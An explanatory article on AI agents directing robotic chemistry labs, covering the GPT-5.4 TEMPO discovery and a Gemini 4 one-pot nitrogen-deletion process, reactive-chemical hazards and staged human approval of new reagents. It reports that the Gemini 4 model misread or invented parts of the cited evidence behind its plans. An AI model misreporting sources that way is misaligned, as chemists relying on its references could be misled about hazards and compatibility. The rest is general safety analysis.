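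Very small reactions can give results that disappear at a larger scale. To check, chemists repeated the reactions of 14 substrate pairs by hand at the bench. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 of them, and more than doubled it for 8. If TEMPO made no difference and each pair's yield were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 14 would improve only about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the effect is real, although the company that ran the robots also chose the pairs and did the repeats.

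Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint and judged the finding new enough to publish. Byrski told Buntz that Molecule.one had also searched the literature with standard tools. Byrski also said that Molecule.one had no plan to release the robots' raw data, so other laboratories can repeat the reactions from the published protocols but can't reanalyse the 10,080 results. OpenAI lists independent replication among the next steps and says the work does not establish whether the method suits manufacturing, which was the original goal.

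The team sent its results to the outside experts three months after the project began. A chemist running three reactions each working day would need about 13 years to run all 10,080. At 12,000 reactions a week, the laboratory could in principle have run them in six days, so most of the three months must have gone on choosing ideas, preparing experiments, interpreting the data, repeating reactions by hand and writing up.

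### The solvent that the chemists removed

In the largest human correction, the chemists removed the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) from the planned experiments because they were concerned that it could react with some of the oxidants. DMSO dissolves an unusually wide range of compounds, which suits robots that dispense chemicals as solutions.

The experiments included oxidants stronger than TEMPO for comparison, to find out whether a mild oxidant had any special advantage, and OpenAI says the concern was about these stronger ones. The sulfur atom in DMSO can take up another oxygen atom, so a strong oxidant may attack the solvent as well as act on the copper catalyst. This kind of side reaction releases heat and uses up the oxidant. It could therefore be a hazard, and it could also spoil the comparison by making the oxidant seem less effective than it is. OpenAI's brief account does not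 separate the two concerns.

DMSO and strong oxidants are familiar chemicals, and a chemist could have put them all on a closed menu. The problem was their combination, which came from a part of the plan included only to make the test of TEMPO fair.

Removing a solvent altogether is simple, but it excludes more than the dangerous pairs. In the earlier example of 10 oxidants, 8 solvents and 5 temperatures, dropping one solvent removes 50 of the 400 experiments. If only three of the oxidants are strong, 15 of those 50 contain a pair of concern. A rule against specific pairs would keep the other 35, but somebody would have to know which pairs to forbid.

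The correction did not prevent the discovery. The reaction scheme that Molecule.one displays uses a mixture of two other solvents. Nobody knows whether DMSO would have worked better with TEMPO than that mixture, because the chemists removed DMSO before anyone could compare the two.

### The model doubted its own suggestion

OpenAI presents TEMPO as a hypothesis that GPT-5.4 proposed and the laboratory confirmed. Jastrzębski, who has written at more length about the model's reasoning, reports that the model was at first doubtful that TEMPO would help. It treated the chemical as an uncertain "mechanistic probe", added to learn how the reaction works rather than to raise the yield.

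That was a sensible view. TEMPO is a stable radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron, and it readily captures other radicals. Chemists add it to a reaction as a test. If the reaction slows or stops, radicals probably take part in it. This was TEMPO's more familiar role in Chan–Lam coupling, and a chemist who thought of it this way would expect it to lower the yield or leave it unchanged. The model seems to have connected this role with TEMPO's use as an oxidant in related areas of chemistry.

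Both accounts can be true, because the reasoning went through three phases and the final proposal could be more hopeful than the first thoughts. The published reasoning, at 9,574 words, has also been abridged and rewritten, so it is a limited guide to how confident the model was at each point.

Jastrzębski calls the outcome "engineered serendipity" and argues that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery. A rough calculation shows why that is plausible. If the first round had divided its 5,000 reactions equally among ten oxidants, TEMPO would have taken 500. A chemist doing three reactions by hand per working day would need about eight months to finish them, a long time to spend on a doubtful idea. The Maria Lab can run them in about seven hours.

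The bench test found the effect with 14 pairs, so detecting it did not require thousands of reactions. A chemist who had decided to try TEMPO could have seen a promising result within a week or two. Running thousands of reactions made it easier to include an unlikely candidate, and showed how widely TEMPO worked and where it failed. Jastrzębski's company sells access to this kind of laboratory. Nobody reran the project with a smaller budget to see what the model would have dropped.

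### Would a closed menu have contained TEMPO?

A long list of oxidants might have included TEMPO. A chemist who was asked for ten, and who knew that Lam and co-workers had once tried TEMPO, could easily have named it.

A short menu probably would not have included this oxidant. Those early results were unimpressive, so anyone choosing the three or four most promising oxidants would have had a reason to leave it out. Many chemists would not have listed any oxidants, because the reaction usually gets its oxygen from the air. The chemists who selected the proposals found the idea surprising, which suggests that they would not have listed it either.

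The open brief contributed most before the robots started, when GPT-5.4 chose a group of substrates whose reactions needed improving and identified the oxidant as worth varying. An ordinary optimiser could then have found the best oxidant from a fixed list of ten. The robots ran fixed grids that people had approved, and the search space grew only between rounds, when the system analysed the data and proposed follow-up experiments.

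The cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, is a better argument for letting the list change. There is little reason to list it until TEMPO itself has worked. After that, trying close relatives is a routine next step, and a chemist could approve them quickly. If the list had stayed closed for the whole campaign, the project could still have discovered that TEMPO helps, but it might have ended with a reaction too expensive for the manufacturers it was meant to serve.

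### Joining two molecules by deleting an atom

The Gemini 4 project aimed for something newer. Its dates and figures come from Сизов (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. On 2 October 2026 the companies connected a model called Gemini 4 Argon to Maria and asked it for new research ideas. They offered some guidance, suggesting for example that promising new reagents might make a new reaction possible. They also required a one-pot process, in which every step takes place in the same vessel. This saves money because nobody has to isolate and purify the product of one step before starting the next.

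Within three days the system had a detailed plan to remove a single nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule. Chemists call such changes skeletal editing because they alter a molecule's framework and not just the groups attached to it. The team's paper describes skeletal editing as a holy grail of organic chemistry.

The plan starts with an amine and an aldehyde, two of the most common types of building block. Reductive amination joins them through the amine's nitrogen atom, giving a carbon–nitrogen–carbon chain. A second reagent then removes the nitrogen, and the two carbon atoms bond directly to each other. Many medicines contain the resulting arrangement of atoms, so the team thought the process could be commercially useful.

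Like reductive amination, the second step already existed. Mark Levin's laboratory at the University of Chicago had published a nitrogen deletion in 2021. Chemistry World's *Nitrogen deletion reaction offers ‘new way to think about molecular editing’* reports that the laboratory's reagent, an unusual kind of amide, drew on decades-old research. According to ChemistryViews, the method worked on both open-chain and cyclic amines, with moderate to good yields. The group also used it to edit lapatinib, a cancer drug. Gemini 4's contribution was to put deletion straight after amination in one vessel, so that chemists could start from simple purchased ingredients.

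Putting two reactions in one pot makes it harder to keep the ingredients from interfering with each other. If each step needs five ingredients and has its own vessel, there are 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs per step that must be compatible, or 20 in total. If all ten ingredients share a vessel, there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. Each of the 25 extra pairs combines an ingredient from one step with an ingredient from the other, and published work on the separate steps may not cover these pairs. Adding the ingredients in sequence helps only if the earlier ones have been used up before the later ones go in.

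### 384 experiments and one success

On 12 October Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, each with a different pair of substrates. A reaction is more useful if it works with many substrates, so the plan covered a wide range of them from the start. Chemists then adjusted the plan. The robots ran it two days later, and Maria took another six days to analyse the results.

The experiments produced some promising intermediates, but the nitrogen did not move. The chemists tested the products themselves and found that the cause was an incompatibility between two starting ingredients used in almost all 384 experiments. The team wrote that neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand, even though the chemists had reviewed and edited the plan.

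"Incompatible" here means that the two ingredients stopped the intended reaction from working. The experiment failed, but the published account of the project describes no fire, injury or damage.

One experiment that Gemini 4 and Maria designed succeeded, and it did not contain the troublesome ingredient. If the plan had used that ingredient in every experiment, all 384 would have failed, and it would have been much harder to tell whether the problem was the ingredient or the idea.

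The failure also shows that a large number of experiments can mislead when they share ingredients, because one bad pairing could ruin nearly all 384 at once. The plan varied the substrates widely but kept much of the rest the same, so the experiments compared substrates before anyone had shown that the reaction worked at all. A small trial of the two steps in one vessel, with several versions of each ingredient, might have revealed the problem with far less effort.

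### From one success to a working process

After finding the cause, the chemists ran several experiments themselves, then asked Gemini 4 and Maria for another plan that would replace the troublesome ingredient and adjust other conditions. This time 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In one of the last runs, the robots got the desired change in six of seven one-pot experiments. By 1 November the team had shown that the process works with a wide range of starting materials.

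The improvement from 1 in 384 to 37 in 96 is too large to be luck, but the second plan also changed other conditions, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from replacing the ingredient. The last result, six successes in seven runs, is encouraging, but with so few runs the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to more than 99%. These counts also include any reaction that worked, even if its yield was poor.

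The team also reported that the AI had hallucinated when interpreting some of the papers it cited, misreading or inventing part of the evidence behind its plans. The main idea still turned out to be right, so a faulty reference does not prove that a proposal is bad. But because of such errors, a chemist who wants to know whether two ingredients are compatible has to check the original paper.

### Who decided what

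OpenAI calls its project "near-autonomous", and Molecule.one uses the same phrase for its work with Gemini 4, but people made different kinds of decisions in each.

| Decision | GPT-5.4 and TEMPO | Gemini 4 and nitrogen deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | Chemists named the reaction class | The companies asked for a new one-pot reaction |
| Main idea | GPT-5.4, with chemists steering between phases | Gemini 4 and Maria, after a suggestion to consider new reagents |
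| First plan | Maria wrote it; chemists removed DMSO | Maria wrote it; chemists adjusted it and missed the incompatibility |
| Interpreting the first round | GPT-5.4 and Maria | Maria analysed the data; chemists found out why the reaction had failed |
| Second round | GPT-5.4 proposed it; chemists approved it | Chemists said which ingredient to replace; Gemini 4 and Maria planned the experiments |
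| Last reported test | Chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand | Robots ran seven one-pot experiments |

In the TEMPO project, the chemists chose four proposals, removed a solvent, and otherwise let the plan run. If they had been unavailable after the first round, GPT-5.4 might still have found the effect, because the data already showed it.

The nitrogen project depended on the chemists much more. Maria's analysis could show that the nitrogen was still in place but not why, so the chemists had to do further tests. If nobody had diagnosed the problem, a sound idea would have looked like a failure. Perhaps the AI could have suspected the right ingredient by comparing the one successful experiment with the failures, since the difference was in the plan. The chemists found the answer first, so the project doesn't show whether the AI would have.

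### Would a closed menu have contained nitrogen deletion?

A menu of chemicals could have included every ingredient. Amines, aldehydes and the reagents for reductive amination are standard, and nitrogen-deleting reagents had been in the literature for five years. But a chemist writing a general-purpose menu would have had little reason to add a nitrogen-deleting reagent. *A Novel and Sustainable Continuous-Flow Approach to Atom Deletion and Insertion* says that difficulties with scale-up, and the need to find new conditions for each type of change, have held back wider use of this family of methods.

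Even with the reagent on the list, a rule about reaction classes could have excluded the process. A campaign limited to reductive amination would have stopped once the two molecules were joined through nitrogen, and one limited to nitrogen deletion would have started from amines that someone had already made. An agent would have needed permission to use both classes and to run one after the other in the same vessel. It could have proposed the process from a closed list of chemicals, provided the list was unusually broad and nobody had restricted how the agent combined them.

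*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* names the two catalogues that lack most of the products as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. Such catalogues list molecules that suppliers expect to be able to make on request, usually by applying established reactions to building blocks they can obtain, so they resemble the output of an enormous closed menu. The products' absence is some independent evidence that the usual reactions and building blocks do not lead to them, at least in the suppliers' current lists. But the comparison covers only exact matches, and a drug chemist can often use a closely related molecule instead.

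In mid-October, during the first round, Molecule.one published a journal entry about "accelerating towards" the discovery of a new reaction class. It now describes the finished work on its home page as "a new one-pot chemical process". Other chemists had already published both steps, so the more modest description is accurate. The result is still more ambitious than TEMPO, because it gives chemists a different way to build a molecule and not just a better yield from a familiar method.

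Neither project tested how much the open brief contributed. A test would give a group of chemists the same goal, robots and number of reactions, have them write a broad menu of options at the start, and let an optimiser search it. For Chan–Lam coupling, such a group might well have found TEMPO. It would have been much less likely to find the nitrogen process, because someone would first have had to think of combining the two reactions.

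## Why is unfamiliar chemistry harder to run safely?

Chemists learn about hazards from particular reactions that somebody has run and measured. Published work on two separate reactions may not cover what happens when they share a vessel, as they do in the Gemini 4 process. These gaps are the main safety argument for a closed search space. People who write a fixed list can favour reactions with measured hazards and examine the others before the campaign starts, while an agent that proposes additions keeps bringing in chemistry with little or no hazard data.

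### What a safety data sheet leaves out

Suppliers send a safety data sheet with each chemical. The sheet covers whether the substance burns, whether it is poisonous, how to store it and which broad types of material to keep away from it. It can't cover the mixture a chemist makes by combining the substance with four others.

A substance's reactivity can vary with its conditions, according to *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study of industrial accidents by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates them. Besides the substance itself, the hazard depends on the temperature, pressure, quantity and concentration, on what else is in the vessel, and on impurities that happen to act as catalysts.

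Chemists fill the gap by testing. In differential scanning calorimetry, for example, an instrument steadily heats a few milligrams of a sample and records the heat it gives off. This shows roughly the temperature at which the sample starts to decompose and how much energy it releases. Many of these measurements stay inside companies. One company that the Board visited had a database of more than 60,000 test results, but the companies the Board surveyed did not usually share such data because they worried about legal liability, trade secrets, and outsiders misreading results that take expertise to interpret. A reaction can therefore be familiar to one firm and unfamiliar to other chemists, with its test data missing from the public text used to train language models.

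When a reaction class is new, nobody knows how much heat the reaction releases or how fast, how much gas it produces, or whether its by-products are stable. A robotic screen may not supply the answers, because its instruments usually measure how much product has formed, not how warm the well became.

### Hazard data follow the discovery

Safety testing usually begins once a reaction looks useful enough to run on a larger scale. *Process Safety Assessment of the Iron-Catalyzed 1,2-cis-Selective Glycal Aminoglycosylation* covers a reaction for building sugar-containing molecules. The chemists found that its reagents, catalysts and typical products were all stable at temperatures more than 100 °C above the reaction temperature. They then used the reaction to make several grams of a biologically valuable product. They expected the reaction itself to release little heat, but left measuring that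 heat to future studies.

Later tests can also reveal hazards in chemistry that has already been used. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* describes how chemists improved their own earlier route to a type of sulfur-containing building block. They suspected that one compound from the earlier chemistry might be hazardous, so they measured it along with several related substances. The most worrying was an ingredient that the original method required. Two standard formulas that estimate explosive behaviour from heat measurements both classed it as potentially able to sustain an explosion. These were estimates, not explosion tests, but they supported the team's decision to avoid that group of compounds in the new route.

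The reagents that delete nitrogen atoms belong to a family called anomeric amides, in which the amide's nitrogen carries two oxygen atoms. Levin came across them by chance in the work of Stephen Glover in Australia, as Chemistry World reported in 2021. Researchers already knew that some members of the family were dangerous. *Mutagenicity and DNA damage studies of N-acyloxy-N-alkoxyamides* (2003) describes the group of anomeric amides that includes Levin's reagent as direct-acting mutagens, which react with DNA without first breaking down into something more reactive.

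The evidence of toxicity was published 18 years before the nitrogen deletion reaction, but in papers about DNA damage. A chemist or an agent that read only papers on nitrogen deletion could have missed it, and the Chemistry World article does not mention it. Glover's *Mutagenicity of N-acyloxy-N-alkoxyamides*, from 2023, connects the two subjects and includes both nitrogen deletion and skeletal editing in its keywords. It also relates the compounds' structures to their mutagenicity, which varies within the family, so a laboratory would need data on the particular reagent it planned to use.

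Descriptions of the reagent's stability are less specific. *Influence of Cage Effects in Directing the Outcome* mentions that chemists can make it "safely and efficiently on multigram scale", and the supplier Enamine describes it as a low-melting solid that is stable at 0 °C in *N-(Benzyloxy)-N-(pivaloyloxy)-4-(trifluoromethyl)-benzamide*. These remarks help people make or store the reagent, but neither reports how much heat it would release if it decomposed. Chemists are also still changing the molecule. *Structure–Reactivity Relationships of Anomeric Amide Reagents in Nitrogen Deletion* (2025) introduces new versions that react faster, one of which gives better yields in some cases. Each version is a new substance, so results for the original may not apply to it.

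### Fifty more pairs to check

A list of *n* chemicals contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

different pairs. Fifty chemicals make 1,225 pairs. The 51st can meet each of the other 50, so it adds 50 pairs and brings the total to 1,275.

Suppose a chemist needs ten minutes to check a pair. Checking the original list takes about 204 hours, or five working weeks, and if the list is closed, the chemist does this only once, before anything runs. Adding one chemical requires a little over eight more hours. If an agent adds ten chemicals in a day, it creates 545 new pairs, which take 91 hours to check. A laboratory with an open list has to keep checking new pairs, and each addition takes longer to check as the list grows.

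Checking two mild solvents takes less than ten minutes, and software can look up many pairs in seconds. But checking only pairs can miss hazards, because two chemicals may be harmless together until a third catalyses a reaction between them. A list of 50 chemicals contains 19,600 groups of three, and adding a 51st creates another 1,225. Seven of the nine companies that answered a U.S. Chemical Safety Board survey used tables of incompatible chemicals, and most of those tables covered only two chemicals at a time.

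An automated laboratory can turn such a table into a rule that software enforces. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design in which a simulated copy of the laboratory checks every plan before the robots run it, and rejects combinations of reagents that could react dangerously. It draws on *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories that writes the permitted states of a laboratory as a set:

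*C* = {*x* : *c<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every *i*}.

Here *x* is the relevant state of the laboratory at one moment, such as the temperatures, pressures and contents of each vessel, and each *c<sub>i</sub>* is one limit. If a vessel must not go above 80 °C, its limit is *c* = *T* − 80. The software accepts 75 °C, where *c* = −5, but rejects 90 °C, where *c* = +10. Limits on which chemicals may come into contact have the same form and make up the framework's "Knowledge Boundary".

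Someone has to know about an incompatibility before they can write a limit for it. If an agent proposes a chemical that isn't in the table of limits, the software has nothing to check, so it must either refuse the chemical or let it through unchecked. Refusing it restricts the agent to chemicals already in the table.

*Safe-SDL* describes a second layer of protection that acts during an experiment. It compares the agent's command with the state of the equipment and, if the command would take the system out of the safe region, makes the smallest correction that keeps it inside. For a chemical reactor, the calculation uses equations for how fast the reaction proceeds and how fast heat escapes. Engineers can measure these rates for a known reaction but would have to guess them for a new one. If the guesses are wrong, the mathematical guarantee that the reactor stays in the safe region may not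 hold.

The central concern of *Safe-SDL* is that language models can write instructions that look correct but are physically dangerous. A trained chemist may recognise the early signs of overheating and step in, but an unattended robot responds only to what its builders have programmed it to detect. *Safe-SDL* cites Leong and colleagues (2025), among others, for the view that people deploying self-driving laboratories should prioritise safety and increase autonomy gradually under human oversight. Under this gradual approach, an agent choosing chemicals would start with substances whose combinations people have already examined.

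According to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, machine-learning models also extrapolate poorly into unexplored chemistry, and an agent acting on a bad prediction may waste hours of robot time or create hazardous conditions. The search method can add to this problem because the κσ(*x*) term in an optimiser's score favours combinations with few results nearby, and safety data are likely to be scarce for those combinations too. The review recommends uncertainty-aware methods as part of the remedy. They could help if the designers also made the software more cautious when a hazard is uncertain, but the usual formula includes only uncertainty about yield, which is a different quantity from uncertainty about hazard.

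### How hot could the mixture get?

Many useful reactions release heat. Chemists estimate the worst case by assuming that none of it escapes and that all of the limiting ingredient reacts. The result is the adiabatic temperature rise:

Δ*T* = (−Δ*H*)*C*/(ρ*c<sub>p</sub>*).

Δ*H* is the heat of reaction per mole. It is negative when the reaction releases heat, so −Δ*H* is then positive. *C* is the concentration of the ingredient that runs out first. The density ρ multiplied by the specific heat *c<sub>p</sub>* gives the heat needed to warm one litre of the mixture by one degree.

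A reaction that releases 100 kJ per mole, run at 1 mole per litre in a solvent that stores 1.8 kJ per litre per degree, could warm the mixture by about 56 degrees (100 × 1 ÷ 1.8), from 25 °C to 81 °C. Doubling the concentration would double the rise to 111 degrees. In water, which stores about 4.2 kJ per litre per degree, the original reaction would warm the mixture by only 24 degrees. An agent that changes the solvent or the concentration can therefore change the hazard a great deal without adding an unfamiliar chemical.

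Whether 81 °C is dangerous depends on what happens at that temperature. If the solvent boils at 70 °C, a closed vessel will build up pressure. If one of the ingredients begins to decompose at 80 °C, the intended reaction can set off a second one whose heat adds to the 56-degree rise. If nothing decomposes below 180 °C and the solvent boils at 150 °C, the same reaction has a wide safety margin.

Chemists can often estimate Δ*H* for a reaction they have never run from the bonds that break and form, but the estimate covers only the reaction they have in mind. In the TEMPO project, a calculation for the coupling alone would have missed a strong oxidant attacking the DMSO, because that reaction was not part of the plan. With a familiar mixture, somebody has probably already seen the side reactions.

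### From a microlitre to a litre

A runaway reaction produces heat faster than the heat escapes. The heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces even more heat. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards* describes the result as steep and accelerating temperature increases, which in a closed reactor or tank can raise the pressure until the vessel bursts.

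A larger batch is harder to cool because a mixture makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. A microlitre fills a cube with sides of 1 millimetre, and a litre fills one with sides of 10 centimetres. The litre has a million times the volume but only ten thousand times the surface, so it has a hundredth as much surface per unit of volume. In general, the ratio of surface to volume falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in volume.

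Suppose a reaction in a 1-microlitre well settles at half a degree above its surroundings, where it loses heat as fast as it produces it. If a litre of the mixture loses heat equally well through each square centimetre of surface, it would have to be 50 degrees warmer than its surroundings to lose the heat that the reaction produces at the well's temperature. But a common rule of thumb is that reaction rates double with every 10 degrees, so at 50 degrees warmer the mixture would produce heat 32 times as fast. With these numbers, heat loss never matches heat production, and the temperature climbs until the ingredients run low, which could mean a rise of most of the 56 degrees in the earlier example. In the screen, the same reaction would have given a good yield at nearly room temperature.

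The energy released also increases with volume. At 1 mole per litre, a microlitre of that reaction mixture releases a tenth of a joule, while a litre releases 100 kilojoules, enough to bring about 300 millilitres of tap water to the boil.

When chemists scale up a reaction that releases heat, they can control it by cooling the vessel, diluting the mixture or adding one ingredient slowly so that little of it builds up unreacted. To take these precautions, they need to know that the reaction releases heat, and a microlitre screen may not reveal this. Scale-up can also happen early in a project, such as when chemists repeat a robot's promising results by hand to isolate the product.

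This is a strong objection to scaling up new reactions without measurements, but a weaker one to letting an agent try them in a well plate. Heat from an unfamiliar mixture will seldom injure anyone while every reaction stays at a microlitre, and a limit on quantity can keep reactions that small.

### Hazards that remain at small scale

Microlitre reactions still require larger amounts of material elsewhere in the laboratory. If a robot adds 10 microlitres of a reagent solution to each of 5,000 wells, somebody must prepare at least 50 millilitres of that stock solution, and it may stand on the equipment for hours or days. The stock solution is usually more concentrated than the final mixture, so its adiabatic temperature rise can be larger. The reagent can also react with its solvent. If someone dissolved a strong oxidant in a solvent that it attacks, the bottle would hold thousands of times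 as much of the dangerous mixture as any well.

Waste brings together chemicals that no experiment combined. A laboratory running 12,000 reactions a week at 50 microlitres each produces 0.6 litres of reaction mixture a week, plus the solvent used to rinse its equipment. If all of it goes into one container, chemicals from Monday's plate mix with those from Thursday's. The agent may have checked every pair within each experiment, but in the waste any chemical can mix with any other, or with products that nobody has identified. If the campaign has used *n* chemicals, those chemicals alone can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs.

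Gases and vapours are a further exception. Nitrogen deletion releases one molecule of nitrogen gas for every nitrogen atom it removes from the substrate. At 1 mole per litre, a litre of mixture could give off about 24 litres of gas. In a sealed vessel with as much free space as liquid, the gas would raise the pressure by about 24 atmospheres. The pressure would rise by the same amount in a tiny sealed vial filled in the same proportion. The vial stores much less energy and is less likely to hurt anyone if it bursts, but it can still spray its contents over the equipment. A chemist can foresee this gas because the mechanism of nitrogen deletion is known, but may not foresee gas from an unfamiliar reaction.

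Unlike nitrogen, some volatile products can be harmful in small amounts. A small drop has a large surface for its volume, which lets vapour escape as well as heat. If each of 384 one-microlitre wells produced a toxic gas at 1 mole per litre, the plate would release about 9 millilitres of gas. Spread evenly through an enclosure of one cubic metre, that is 9 parts per million, and the workplace limits for some toxic gases are below one part per million.

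Products can be toxic or legally controlled even when the reaction releases no dangerous heat or gas. A stable product can still harm the person who opens the plate. Some laws cover whole families of related structures, so a molecule nobody has made before can already be illegal to make or hold without a licence. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* separates safety, which concerns unintentional harm, from security, which concerns intentional harm. An agent that makes a restricted compound as a side product of ordinary work has caused a safety problem, although the laboratory may then have to secure the compound. Screening the ingredients is not enough to prevent this, because permitted ingredients can form restricted products. Someone also has to check the products the agent expects, and even then an unexpected one can get through.

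### What accidents in industry suggest

A 2002 study by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board provides the fullest evidence on how reactive chemicals cause accidents. It covers 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals outside the federal process safety rules of both the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency.

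Those rules work largely from lists. OSHA's list had 137 highly hazardous chemicals, only 38 of them listed for being highly reactive. It chose those using a fire-safety rating that scores how unstable a substance is by itself, from 0 to 4. Only 10% of the incidents involved a chemical with a published rating of 3 or 4, while about 60% involved chemicals with a rating of 0 or none at all. The rating was a poor guide because it mostly didn't cover what happens when substances mix. Incompatible chemicals accounted for 36% of the incidents and runaway reactions for 35%. The Board concluded that "using lists of chemicals is an inadequate approach" to regulating reactive hazards, and that regulators and industry should consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions they are used in.

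This conclusion counts against giving an agent an open search space with a list of forbidden chemicals, because that arrangement resembles the system that missed more than half of the incidents. A closed search space allows only the chemicals on a list, but those can also form dangerous combinations, just as chemicals with the lowest rating took part in serious accidents. A closed list makes it possible to check the combinations in advance, but it makes the laboratory safer only if somebody checks them.

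The location of the accidents supports the concern about bottles and waste. Reaction vessels made up only 25% of the equipment involved, while storage tanks and other process equipment made up more than 65%. Most of the accidents happened at chemical plants and other sites that handle chemicals in bulk, so the proportions may be quite different in a laboratory. Still, a safety check of only the planned reactions would have missed many of these hazards.

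The study also contains the best evidence against the case for closed spaces. More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in public literature, so the companies had either not found the information or not acted on it. Roughly one in five incidents had some information about the cause, and more than 60% of those involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. Five of the nine companies surveyed considered computer tools for finding such hazards "not valuable".

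However, unfamiliar chemistry may still be riskier than familiar chemistry. Industry mostly runs familiar processes, so most of its accidents would involve known hazards even if new reactions were much more dangerous. Suppose 99% of operations involve documented hazards and cause 90% of the accidents. The other 1%, which involve undocumented hazards, would cause the remaining 10%, so each of those operations would be 11 times as likely to end in an accident. The Board did not count the operations that went safely, so nobody can calculate the true ratio from its data.

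Common laboratory reagents can be hazardous as well. *Inherently Safer Process Design* reports that a number of common peptide coupling reagents, which help join amino acids and which a chemist might well put on a standard menu, gave off significant heat when they decomposed in screening tests. Chemists can use such results to replace a reagent or set a safe temperature before scaling up, and they could do the same with a new reagent once somebody had tested it. Familiarity is a rough sign that such data exist, but a laboratory could ask for the data directly.

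A strict preference for old chemistry could also make a laboratory more dangerous. According to the University of Chicago's *Building molecules like Tinkertoys?*, earlier processes similar to nitrogen deletion generated a very toxic molecule, which Levin's reagent avoids. Levin said that chemists had underused this class of reactions because they were "just awful to work with". The newer reagent comes from a family of mutagens, so it is hazardous too. To choose between the two processes, a laboratory would have to compare how much of each harmful substance its staff might encounter.

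## How can the space be opened in stages?

A laboratory finds out how hazardous a new reagent is by testing it, but a closed search space prevents that test. Staged expansion is a compromise in which people open the space one step at a time, based on evidence and approval at each step. The agent may propose any chemical, but the first approval covers only one very small experiment, and the laboratory allows more as results come in. Some parts of this procedure already work in laboratories, while others are only proposals.

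### From a request to a larger batch

Suppose the agent in the earlier Chan–Lam campaign wants to add an eleventh oxidant to its list of ten. It files a request that gives the chemical's name, its role, the ingredients it will contact, the quantity per reaction, the expected benefit and the hazard evidence. The request links to the original documents because an agent can misread or invent a reference, as in the Gemini 4 project. The form needs separate answers for "tests found no hazard" and "no tests found", since a blank could mean either.

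Software then screens the request. It can compare the chemical with lists of controlled substances, look up each new pair in a table of incompatible chemicals, and estimate the worst-case temperature rise. If it finds a known danger, it can reject the request without human review. A missing table entry doesn't show that a pair is safe, so a person reviews any pair without data.

The reviewer can approve a narrower scope than the agent asked for. With 8 solvents and 5 temperatures, approving the oxidant without conditions would allow 40 new experiments for each pair of substrates, while approving it for only two solvents and the two lowest temperatures would allow four. The sign-off records who approved the scope and when the approval expires, for example after 96 reactions or 30 days. The approval needs to expire because the rest of the list keeps changing. If the agent adds five chemicals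 during the month, the oxidant can form five pairs that the reviewer never considered.

The first run uses a very small volume in a ventilated enclosure, with a chemist present. The small volume limits the harm but also makes heat harder to detect, so the chemists measure heat by calorimetry and gas in separate tests. Their approval must cover the stock solution and the waste as well as the reaction.

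If the measurements look safe, the laboratory can allow a larger volume, and the size of that step matters. Take the earlier example of a reaction that settles half a degree above its surroundings in a 1-microlitre well and doubles its rate with every 10 degrees. In a larger vessel of the same shape, the steady temperature rise *x* satisfies

*x* = *a* × 2<sup>*x*/10</sup>,

where *a* is the rise there would be if warming did not speed up the reaction. Each tenfold increase in volume multiplies *a* by about 2.15, because the surface grows more slowly than the volume. The mixture would settle about 1.1 degrees above its surroundings at 10 microlitres, 2.7 degrees at 100 microlitres and 9 degrees at 1 millilitre. At 10 millilitres the equation has no solution, which means that heat loss never catches up and the reaction runs away.

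A laboratory that increases the reaction volume tenfold at a time, and stops if the mixture warms by more than 5 degrees, would stop at 1 millilitre. A laboratory that jumped from 10 microlitres to 10 millilitres would have seen the mixture warm by only about one degree before the jump.

Unattended runs need their own approval. A laboratory might allow a millilitre during the day but only microlitres overnight, when no chemist is there to notice a warning sign. If a result is unexpected at any stage, the laboratory returns the reagent to a smaller scale until somebody has explained the result.

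### A limit that nobody wrote down

An approved scope protects people only if everyone who handles the material knows the scope. In January 2010, an explosive compound detonated in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University. A graduate student lost three fingers and suffered burns and eye damage, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues report on Texas Tech lab incident*.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the two professors in charge of the project "believed they had verbally established" a quantity limit of 100 milligrams. *Academic Lab Safety Under Examination* (2011), a news report on the investigation, adds that they had told only some of the students. The laboratory had no written policy on how much anyone could make. None of the students the investigators interviewed, including the two working with the compound, knew about the limit.

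The injured student was in the fifth year of graduate study but had never worked with such materials before this project. The CSB's case study says the student had read the literature independently and received no formal training. Texas Tech University's *The Accident* says the student was using greater quantities "than was prudent", outside a fume hood and without a blast shield.

Software could have enforced this limit if a robot had been doing the work, because a dispenser capped at 100 milligrams does not depend on anyone's memory. But people also do some of the work by hand in automated laboratories. The chemists in the TEMPO project repeated 14 of the robots' reactions at the bench, where a rule in the robots' software would not have applied. The scope therefore has to cover the chemical wherever people use it, with the limit written in the protocol and on the bottle.

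Texas Tech rewrote its safety plan and training after the explosion and updated the plan again in April 2015. The CSB closed its recommendation to the university that June, more than five years after the explosion (CSB, 2015).

### An agent that could not approve its own campaign

The closest published example of the approval step is *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), from Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group at the University of Toronto. In it, an agent controlled the measurements but not the chemistry. The test reaction joins two identical molecules to make a dye. A plate held 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls.

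The paper gives two accounts of who designed the plate. Its description of the experiment says the agent proposed the screen from the oxidants in the laboratory and chemists reviewed it, but its list of limitations says humans designed it. People mixed the reactions by hand. The agent then chose which well to measure next on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components partly by mass.

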